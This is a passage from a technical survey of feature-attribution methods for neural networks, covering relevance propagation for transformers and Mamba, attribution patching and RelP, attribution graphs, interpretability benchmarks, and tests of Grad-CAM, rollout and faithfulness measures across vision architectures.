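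The comparison does not include CP-LRP, so it doesn't isolate how much of the gain comes from averaging. *Playing the Network Backward* provides some evidence. It applied the same kind of averaging to a version of the alpha-beta rule on ViT-B/16. Using 50 copies raised the share of images in which the map's highest point fell on the object from 72.4% to 76.1%. However, the pixel-flipping score worsened from 6.97 to 7.72 (lower is better), and the time per image rose from 0.10 to 4.93 seconds. Averaging thus seems to improve localization but not faithfulness.

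### Attribution as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* aims for a more general account by treating backward rules as strategies in a two-player game. Play starts at the output neuron and moves back through the network. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues, and the turn passes to the opponent when play crosses a negative weight. The paper proves that an input's gradient equals the weighted total of visits to that input on one player's turns minus the weighted total on the other's.

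In a second game, the players choose their routes at random, and this reproduces the alpha-beta rule. Among the positive contributions $a_iw_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, the probability of moving to neuron $i$ is

$$\pi_i\propto(a_iw_{ij})^{1/\tau}$$

where $\tau$, unlike in DAVE's formula, is a temperature. Contributions of 6 and 2 have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at $\tau=1$, which are the shares that LRP would assign. At $\tau=0.5$ the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. New attribution methods come from changing such settings. Around the settings that localised best on ViT-B/16, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the share of relevance inside the object from 46% to 72%. Faithfulness did not improve steadily along with it.

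The game also lets researchers compare the routes that produce two maps, not just the maps. When the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, the routes changed almost completely. But on ViT-B/16, maps from the plain alpha-beta version still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals, the highest of the methods compared. A user who sees only the heatmap could miss that the network's trained weights had been replaced.

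The exact results hold for ReLU networks. For transformers, they rely on freezing the same quantities as in DAVE, so AttnLRP's softmax rule does not follow from the framework.

### Reusing the rules on state-space models

State-space models process long sequences without a softmax or a table of attention weights. Mamba, the best-known one, updates a memory $h_t$ at every token $x_t$ and reads its output from the memory:

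$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_th_t$$

$A_t$ determines how much of the old memory to keep, $B_t$ how much of the new token to add, and $C_t$ what to read out. All three depend on the input. Computing time grows in proportion to the length of the text, while in standard attention it grows with the square of the length.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapted LRP to the Mamba architecture. Three of the four researchers had worked on CP-LRP, and they again looked for the components that break conservation and repaired them.

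| Part of a Mamba block | Rule in MambaLRP | Relation to earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Freeze the scale | Taken from CP-LRP |
| Convolution | Gamma rule | Taken from older LRP |
| SiLU, an activation similar to GELU | Freeze the ratio of output to input | Derived again |
| Memory update | Freeze $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ | New analysis, same device as frozen attention |
| Gate that multiplies the output | Halve the gradient | Derived again, same split as in AttnLRP |

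Suppose the memory update processes two tokens, $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, with $B$ and $C$ set to 1. The second token determines how much memory to keep, with $A_2=0.5x_2$. The first memory is 2, and the output after the second token is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Gradient × input gives the first token 1 and the second 2. The total is 3, more than the output, because the second token is counted both for its content and for its effect on the memory. Freezing $A_2$ gives each token 1, so the total equals the output, but the second token gets no credit for preserving the first. Freezing attention weights causes the same omission.

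Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method with perturbations in both directions on language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and on Vim-S, a version of Mamba for images. These are the areas between the two curves, where higher is better:

| Method | SST-2 (2.8B) | Medical biographies (2.8B) | ImageNet (Vim-S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
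| Rollout adapted to Mamba | 0.452 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| LRP with only the normalisation rule | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

The fourth row is a simple port of existing rules. It reaches about 70–75% of MambaLRP's score on the two text tasks but little more than half on images. Most of MambaLRP's improvement comes from its rule for the memory update. On Vim-S, removing that rule reduced the score from 4.715 to 0.144, while removing the gate rule reduced it to 4.022 and removing the SiLU rule reduced it to 4.618. The ablation did not remove the normalisation rule, which had mattered most in transformers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found that halving the gradient at the gate worked better than freezing one of its factors, which supports the equal split for products outside attention.

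*LaTIM* (2025) breaks Mamba's computation down into interactions between pairs of tokens, which gives users something similar to an attention table. The method has an exact version and one that introduces a small approximation error. Results on copying, translation and retrieval tasks suggest that Mamba's weak recall over long texts may come from attention to the relevant tokens being sparse and decaying with distance.

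In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) applied MambaLRP to Vision Mamba and compared the resulting maps with records of where people looked. Agreement was strong on chest X-rays. On natural images, the maps covered much the same areas as people's gaze, but the linear correlation between the two was close to zero. Agreement with human gaze does not show that a map is faithful, however. They also compared Vision Mamba with convolutional networks and vision transformers, but used a different attribution method for each, so differences between architectures could come from the attribution methods.

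## Relevance rules for the internal components of language models (2023–2026)

Relevance propagation works backward from the logit to the input and computes a score for every activation in between. Most users discard these scores, but Voita, Talbot and colleagues used some of them in 2019 to rank attention heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to find the parts of a model that carry out a given task, later arrived at almost the same scores, starting from experiments on the parts themselves.

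### Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Activation patching runs a model on one prompt but overwrites the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its value from a second prompt. The resulting change in the output is that component's effect.

Each component needs its own run. Llama-3.1-8B, a medium-sized language model, has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 MLP neurons, so patching all of them one by one is rarely practical. In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Neel Nanda proposed estimating all the effects at once from a gradient:

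$$c(n)\approx(n_{\text{patch}}-n_{\text{orig}})\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial n}$$

Here $n_{\text{orig}}$ and $n_{\text{patch}}$ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and $\mathcal L$ is the output being measured, usually a difference between two logits. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component in the model.

If the patched value is zero, the attribution patching formula becomes gradient × input with a minus sign. Any other value only changes the baseline. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes attribution patching as a rediscovery of gradient × input under a new name.

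It also has the same weaknesses. In the earlier LayerNorm example with the input (3, 1, 2), replacing the 3 with 0 lowers the score by 2.45, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.61. Nanda had found that the approximation worked badly for the residual stream (the token vectors to which every block adds its output), mainly because of LayerNorm and the size of the activations.

### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, a team that included Nanda, kept the formula but replaced the gradient with the coefficient $\rho$ that LRP would use:

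$$c_{\text{RelP}}(n)=(n_{\text{patch}}-n_{\text{orig}})\cdot\rho(n)$$

LRP multiplies an activation by the coefficient to get the activation's relevance. In the LayerNorm example, freezing the scale gives the correct predicted drop, 2.45. LRP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

They tested both approximations on a standard task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The second prompt swaps the two names. Over 100 such pairs, they correlated each approximation with the results of actual activation patching:

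| Model | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, gradient | Attention outputs, RelP | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
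| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Across the study's eight models, RelP agreed better with activation patching in every comparison but one of 24, attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The gains were largest for MLP outputs, where the gradient was nearly useless on GPT-2 large. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62, so it is unclear how well the approximation holds for bigger models.

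The rules all already existed. The paper lists CP-LRP's frozen attention as an option, but its experiments let ordinary gradients through the attention heads instead. The tested version therefore amounts to LibraGrad without its correction for attention.

LRP's conservation guarantee does not apply to these scores either. It covers an activation multiplied by its coefficient, but RelP multiplies the coefficient by the difference between two activations, so the scores may not add up to the effect of swapping the whole prompt.

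RelP can also miss a neuron that is inactive on the first prompt. Suppose a GELU unit has an input of −3 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. Patching that input raises the unit's output by 1.96. The gradient predicts a change of −0.06 and RelP predicts 0.01, because the gradient method uses only the slope at −3 and RelP uses only the ratio of output to input there.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also applied RelP to features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. In one step, RelP found sets of features about as good as those integrated gradients found in ten.

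### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) moved from scoring features to mapping the connections between them. It replaces a language model's MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, it draws a graph whose nodes include the active features, the input tokens and the candidate next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another.

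Two things would normally make such an effect non-linear, namely the attention weights and the division in the normalisation layers. Ameisen and colleagues record both on the original forward pass and hold them constant. What remains between two features is a chain of fixed matrices and additions, so the effect of feature $s$ on the input of feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is a fixed number for that prompt. Suppose an "Oslo" feature has an activation of 4, and a head's matrices convert each unit of it into 0.5 units of what $t$ reads. With an attention weight of 0.9 and a normalisation scale of 2, the contribution is 4 × 0.5 × 0.9 / 2 = 0.9. Doubling the activation would double the contribution exactly.

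In code, this is the same `detach` operation that CP-LRP applies to the same two quantities. In the MLPs, CP-LRP passes relevance through each activation function, whereas an attribution graph stops at every feature and makes it a node. This keeps the non-linearity inside the nodes and the edges linear, but it required the new work of training transcoders. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* that each model needs its own transcoder and that such graphs are usually limited to short prompts.

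Freezing attention has the same drawback here as in CP-LRP. In the earlier example about Anna and Ben, the graph could show a feature for "Oslo" feeding the answer, but not why the head attended to it. The graph therefore leaves out the most interesting step in tasks that are mainly about finding the right place in the text.

Anthropic's researchers addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). A matching score is the dot product of a query and a key, and with normalisation frozen, each of these is a sum of contributions from features. The score therefore splits into one term for every pair of features:

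$$q\cdot k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,m_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the two positions and $m_{ij}$ is fixed by the head's weights. In the example, one large term might pair a "Ben" feature at the query with another at the key. This explains the score before the softmax. It does not directly explain how that score competes with those of all the other tokens.

Tan and colleagues built attribution graphs with AttnLRP, which does not freeze attention. Their nodes are whole token vectors at each layer, so the graphs need no transcoders but are less detailed. Finding the edges takes a separate backward pass for every node, but running several passes in a batch reduced the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds for a 252-token prompt on Qwen3-0.6B.

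### The comparison on MIB

Arora and colleagues compared frozen attention, ordinary gradients and AttnLRP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has 12 combinations of model and task. Each method ranks the model's components, which are the attention heads, MLP blocks and input. The test keeps the highest-ranked components running normally, replaces the values of the others with those from a second prompt, and measures what fraction of the original difference in logits remains. The score is the area under the curve of this fraction as the share of components kept grows from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because removing components that reduce this difference can make it larger than in the full model.

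| Method | Treatment of attention | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama 8B | Addition, Llama 8B | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Ordinary gradient | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| RelP | Frozen | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| RelP+QK | Ordinary gradient | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| GIM | Halved at products, softened softmax | 1.42 | 1.80 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | Halved at products | 1.40 | 1.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
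| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Ordinary gradient | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| Matryoshka | Learned scores | 1.83 | 2.22 | 1.67 | 2.06 |

The labels in the second and third rows are misleading. Arora and colleagues present RelP+QK as a new variant, but it is the version that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested.

With attention frozen, RelP did no better than a random ranking on IOI in GPT-2 small, which makes sense because the task depends on heads attending to the right name. On Llama, by contrast, freezing attention worked much better than ordinary gradients. Unfreezing attention raised the average benchmark score by only 0.13.

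AttnLRP added another 0.47. Like RelP+QK, it uses the ordinary gradient of the softmax, so the improvement must come from halving the gradient at the two products in each attention head (queries by keys and attention weights by values). The earlier AttnLRP experiments changed the softmax and the products together, so they could not isolate this effect. On MIB, propagating relevance through the softmax helped little until the gradient at the products was halved.

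Arora and colleagues also tried a softmax rule designed to conserve relevance, which averaged 0.56, less than freezing attention did. The rule divides by the matching scores, as did the conserving rule that had produced enormous values on LLaMA 2. GIM, a 2026 method, softens the softmax in the backward pass to counter saturation, but it did no better than AttnLRP. GIM also has no rule for activation functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softening.

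Matryoshka attribution trains a score for each component instead of using a propagation rule. The scores start equal, and training takes 500 steps. Each step picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the lower-scoring ones with their values from the second prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of plain gradient descent ranks components, on average, by a weighted form of integrated gradients. With learning switched off, the method scored 1.33, level with AttnLRP, so its advantage comes from the learning.

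Matryoshka has one advantage on the benchmark, which is that it trains on nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The test also gives most of the weight to large sets of components, so Arora and colleagues added a second measure, compactness, which is higher when small sets preserve the answer. Matryoshka scored 0.48 on compactness, integrated gradients 0.47, AttnLRP 0.43, RelP 0.26 and gradient × input 0.15. Matryoshka's large lead over integrated gradients almost disappears on this measure, but AttnLRP remains well ahead of RelP.

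The results also cast doubt on activation patching as a reference. On the test set, Matryoshka's average lead was 0.74 over AttnLRP and 0.92 over the better of two versions of activation patching. AttnLRP, an approximation that takes little compute, thus ranked components better than activation patching, the experiment that RelP was built to imitate. Activation patching changes one component at a time and, like leave-one-out, can miss components that back each other up. RelP's high correlations show that it approximates activation patching well, but not that it finds the best set of components.

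AttnLRP's advantage over gradient × input was much smaller for individual neurons. Over eight tasks on Llama, the averages were 1.63 and 1.49.

### Layer-wise target propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduced LTP, a method that lets users adjust how attention is treated. LTP starts with the vector that the last layer uses to compute the target token's logit and carries it backwards through the network. Each component's score is the dot product of its output with the propagated vector. LTP requires no second prompt.

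At each attention head, the vector splits into three paths, through the values, queries and keys:

$$g_{\text{head}}=\mu_V\,g_V+\mu_Q\,g_Q+\mu_K\,g_K,\qquad\mu_V+\mu_Q+\mu_K=1$$

Setting $\mu_V=1$ would give frozen attention. The default weights are ½ for values and ¼ each for queries and keys, the same weights that AttnLRP produces by halving twice. LTP also takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP, so with default settings LTP and AttnLRP are nearly the same method. However, the paper's main comparisons include neither AttnLRP nor RelP.

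The adjustable weights can be used to test directly what is lost when attention is frozen. On a set of factual sentences, Jantsch and colleagues varied how the weight was divided between the paths that carry content (the values and the corresponding branch of the MLP) and the paths that control it (queries, keys and gates). Scores for input tokens were most faithful with 50–70% of the weight on content, while scores for heads and neurons were best with about 20%. Freezing attention therefore seems to harm rankings of components more than heatmaps over the input. This may be why CP-LRP did well in its original tests on text, which scored only inputs.

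On the same factual sentences, LTP ranked the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct better than attribution patching did. Its total score for keeping and removing the top components was 123.5, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching. On IOI the two methods scored close together, at 86.9 and 84.4, and a baseline that ranked attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9.

Jantsch and colleagues also patched all 1,024 heads individually for 200 IOI prompts. LTP's scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. LTP saves more time over activation patching as the text gets longer. For questions about a passage, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371.

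### Contrastive attribution of real failures

Most of these experiments use short prompts built from templates, where the researchers already know which word should matter. Tan and colleagues tested whether relevance scores help with mistakes that models make on ordinary benchmarks. They used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the logits of the first wrong token and a correct alternative. The sign of a token's relevance shows whether it favours the mistake (positive) or the correction (negative).

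The method needs a suitable pair of tokens, the first wrong token and an alternative to it. Several language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals. Tan and colleagues kept a case only if replacing the wrong token with the alternative led the model to a correct answer and the two tokens' logits differed by more than 1. Two of the authors then judged whether the heatmap explained the mistake and, if it did not, whether the attribution graph did.

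| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | Heatmap informative in most cases |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for agents | 300 | 17.0% | Heatmap informative in most cases |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | Heatmap informative in most cases |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | Many cases unexplained even with the graph |

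About 196 of the 926 failures were usable, so even a perfect success rate would have explained only about a fifth of all the failures. The strict selection makes the remaining cases cleaner, but it excludes mistakes that build up over several steps and mistakes the model could not recover from. The failures came from small models, with 0.6 billion parameters for three benchmarks and 4 billion for GAIA2.

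The most common pattern was too little relevance on an important token. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma despite a prompt for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. The word "commas" in the prompt had no negative relevance in this model but clearly negative relevance in Qwen3-4B. Mathematical mistakes were harder to explain. When Qwen3-0.6B wrote a wrong digit after "1.4" while calculating a power of 1.0175, the heatmap could not show how it had done the calculation. Tan and colleagues suggest that showing this would require tracing individual neurons.

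People who judge whether a heatmap explains a mistake already know the right answer, and it is easy to find a pattern in hindsight. Tan and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't depend on this judgement. Masking the highest-scoring input tokens, about two on average, was enough to make the model stop preferring the wrong token.

Tan and colleagues' comparison of model sizes is less convincing. In larger models that avoided the mistake, relevance became more negative for the instruction, the rest of the prompt and the answer so far. They take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But relevance scores approximately divide up the difference between the two logits. When a larger model prefers the correct token, that difference becomes negative, so the total relevance tends to become negative too, whatever the reason for the improvement. Only how the change is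 distributed over the tokens can provide evidence about the reason.

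## Tests of whether attribution methods carry over between architectures (2024–2026)

Papers that introduce an attribution method usually test it on one kind of network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar et al., August 2026) tested 13 existing methods on eight image classifiers, using the same settings and the same 1,000 photographs for each. The photographs came from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that includes an outline of each object.

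| Network | How it mixes information between positions |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution |
| ViT-B/16 | Softmax attention between all patches |
| Swin-B | Attention within small windows that shift between layers |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a shortened list of keys and values |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid over the whole image |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution combined with attention |
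| EfficientViT-B1 and B2 | Linear attention, which has no softmax |

Of the transformers tested, only ViT-B/16 has a class token; the others end in a grid of features, like a convolutional network. Besides methods already described, the test included Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM), VarGrad (the variance of the gradients that SmoothGrad averages), GradientSHAP (a form of integrated gradients with random baselines) and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the class's score. Nishankar and colleagues measured faithfulness, localisation, stability, concentration and computing time.

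### Localisation

The localisation test was the pointing game, with the object's bounding box as the target. The box covers 59% of the image on average, so random points score about 0.61.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
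| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM did well on six networks and poorly on the two with linear attention. To summarise such changes, Nishankar and colleagues ranked the 11 methods that run on every network and correlated the rankings for each pair of networks. The correlation averaged 0.35 across pairs and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

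Much of this disagreement comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Recalculating from the published scores without them raises the average correlation to 0.60 and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 to 0.87. The gradient and perturbation methods therefore kept almost the same order on these two networks, while the two CAM methods fell from near the top to the bottom. The lowest correlation, −0.34, is between two transformers, Swin-B and EfficientViT-B1, so dividing the models into convolutional networks and transformers doesn't describe the results well.

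Grad-CAM's perfect pointing-game scores also look less impressive on a stricter test. The pointing game checks only a map's highest point, so Nishankar and colleagues measured the fraction of a map's total attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline. Chance level on this measure is 0.18.

| Network | Grad-CAM | VarGrad | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
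| ViT-B/16 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Swin-B | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| MobileViT | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

None of the tested methods placed more than 60% of its map on the object. VarGrad beat Grad-CAM on three networks and tied with it on two, but Grad-CAM did clearly better on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S. The test did not include rollout, AttnLRP or the perturbation methods.

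Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to its linear attention, which lets every position draw on the whole image and so makes the final features more uniform. In 20 images, the strength of EfficientViT's features varied about half as much across positions as in Swin-B. Mixing information across the whole image is probably not the full explanation, since ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S also do this and Grad-CAM works on both.

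The networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared 11 models, including two sizes of ViT, using five attribution methods, and found that size alone had no consistent effect.

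### Why Grad-CAM++ became unstable

Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradients over all positions. Grad-CAM++ uses only the positive gradients and gives each position its own weight $\alpha$:

$$w_k=\sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right),\qquad \alpha^k_{ij}=\frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 f}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 f}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}+\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 f}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

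Nishankar and colleagues measured stability by adding small amounts of noise to an image and recording how much the map changed, so lower numbers mean more stable maps. They reran this test for both CAM methods on 100 images.

| Network | Grad-CAM, median | Grad-CAM++, median | Grad-CAM++, worst image | Grad-CAM++, constant maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 | 2.03 | 523 | 12 |
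| Swin-B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 | 0.77 | 11.5 | 78 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 23,000 | 16 |

They blame the denominator of $\alpha$, which can pass through zero. They argue that with global attention, every token affects the logit through the same softmax, so the sum in the denominator has many terms of different signs, which can cancel the rest of the denominator. With attention windows, the sum has few terms and the denominator stays away from zero.

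The choice of layer undermines this account, although the measurements fit it. On every network except ViT-B/16, the features $A$ come from the final grid, after the last attention step. Swin-B only averages this grid and applies a linear classifier, so its attention windows cannot affect the derivatives in the formula. The attention in MaxViT-S also comes before the grid, yet Grad-CAM++ failed on that network.

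The code suggests a simpler cause. The pytorch-grad-cam library, which produced the main results, does not calculate second and third derivatives. It follows the original derivation of Grad-CAM++ and uses the square and cube of the first derivative $g$ instead, which reduces the weight to

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{2+g\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}}$$

apart from a tiny constant. In a convolutional network, $A$ usually comes out of a ReLU and can't be negative. Since only positive gradients count, the denominator is then at least 2. A transformer's features can be negative. With $g=0.1$, a channel whose features add up to −19.9 gets a weight of 100, and one whose features add up to −20.1 gets −100, so a small change in the image can reverse the map. How often this happens depends on the size of the gradients and sums in each network, which the benchmark does not report.

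Grad-CAM's stability on ViT-B/16 depended on the implementation. The library's version averaged 1.94, while a second implementation that read the same layer averaged 0.27. This adds to the evidence that "Grad-CAM" on a ViT can mean many different calculations. The main stability results also come from a single random seed, and a few extreme images can dominate an average. VarGrad, for instance, scored 73.5 on Swin-B and 0.86 on PVT-v2.

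### Why rollout and AttnLRP ran on only one network

Attention rollout and AttnLRP, the two methods in the benchmark that were designed for transformers, ran only on ViT-B/16.

Rollout multiplies square attention matrices and reads off the class token's row. It would have to be redefined for the other six transformers, because they have no class token and most of them have no such matrices. PVT-v2 shortens the list of keys, so its matrices have fewer columns than rows. Swin-B has a separate matrix for each window and merges patches between stages. Linear attention never computes an attention matrix.

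AttnLRP can in principle handle any operation that has a propagation rule, but its library has no rules for the attention in the other six transformers. Nishankar and colleagues left the cells for these models empty because the library would have fallen back on general-purpose rules, and the results would not have represented AttnLRP. The rules in *HiLRP* suggest that researchers can write the missing rules one architecture at a time. An older LRP implementation in the Captum library did not run on any of the tested networks.

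Methods designed for transformers had no clear advantage in localisation on ViT-B/16. AttnLRP scored 0.83 in the pointing game, behind Grad-CAM, LIME and SmoothGrad, and Rollout scored 0.64, barely above chance. Rollout's maps were the most stable, at 0.09, but they were also nearly flat, and a completely flat map would score as perfectly stable.

Methods that need only the network's output avoid the compatibility problem. Gu and colleagues, for example, ran their search methods on a ViT and two convolutional networks, though the best way to start the search depended on the network. Grouping neighbouring regions worked best on one convolutional network, while sampling many small masks worked best on the other and on the ViT.

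### A faithfulness measure that could not separate the methods

For faithfulness, the benchmark's main measure was faithfulness correlation. It replaces a random set $S$ of 224 pixels, adds up the pixels' attribution scores $R_i$, and records how far the class's output falls. After 20 such sets, it correlates the sums with the falls:

$$\mathrm{FC}=\mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}R_i,\;f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

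The averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085. A statistical test found no significant difference among the 11 methods (p = 0.57). A second measure, which removes pixels in order of their scores, did slightly better, but its result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). On this second measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 with ResNet-50 and −0.093 with MaxViT-S.

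The settings probably explain much of this failure. The 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the image, and losing that many scattered pixels hardly affects a classifier. With only 20 sets, correlations between two unrelated quantities would vary across images with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and Nishankar and colleagues measured 0.22 to 0.25. They used 20 sets instead of the usual 100 to save time, and they limit their conclusion to this configuration.

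They also took the absolute value of every attribution score, so that evidence against the class counted as evidence for it. This may have disadvantaged methods with signed scores, since *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) found that raw scores often do better than absolute ones.

The published averages also vary more than averages over 1,000 images should. That many images would reduce noise of this size to less than 0.01, so an average of 0.085 would be a real effect, but with about 50 images it could easily be chance. On three of the networks, all 33 pointing-game scores are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images. Some results may rest on fewer images than the paper states, and differences of a few hundredths would then not be meaningful. A smaller sample would not explain Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to 0.55.

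*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and broader study, had already found that the choice of measure matters. It applied 20 measures to 17 attribution methods, using three image classifiers (two convolutional networks and DeiT). The measures disagreed about as much on DeiT as on the other two. For gradient × input and occlusion, the measures agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. A researcher who picks one or two measures can therefore influence which method ranks highest. Klein and colleagues based their final rankings on all 20 measures but averaged them over the networks, which hides the kind of change that the 2026 benchmark looked for. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also found that the type of model affects how consistently a measure ranks methods from one image to the next.

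### SaCo and random maps

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, found that standard perturbation tests sometimes ranked random maps above established methods such as Transformer Attribution. In one example on ViT-B, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the pixels were ranked by Transformer Attribution, raw attention or a random map. A random map scatters the missing pixels over the whole image, which may confuse the model even if those pixels were unimportant.

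Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), sorts the pixels by score and divides them into $K$ equal groups, usually ten. It replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour and restores it before moving to the next. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the scores in group $i$ and $\Delta_i$ the fall in the class's probability when that group is missing. SaCo then compares every pair of groups:

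$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}|s_i-s_j|}$$

where group 1 has the highest scores, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if $\Delta_i\ge\Delta_j$ and −1 otherwise. Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group correctly outranks the other two, which earns 3 and 5 points. The second and third are in the wrong order, which costs 2. SaCo is therefore (3 + 5 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. A mistake costs more if the map claimed a large difference between the groups.

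Random maps have an expected score of zero. These are the results for ImageNet, averaged over three vision transformers:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
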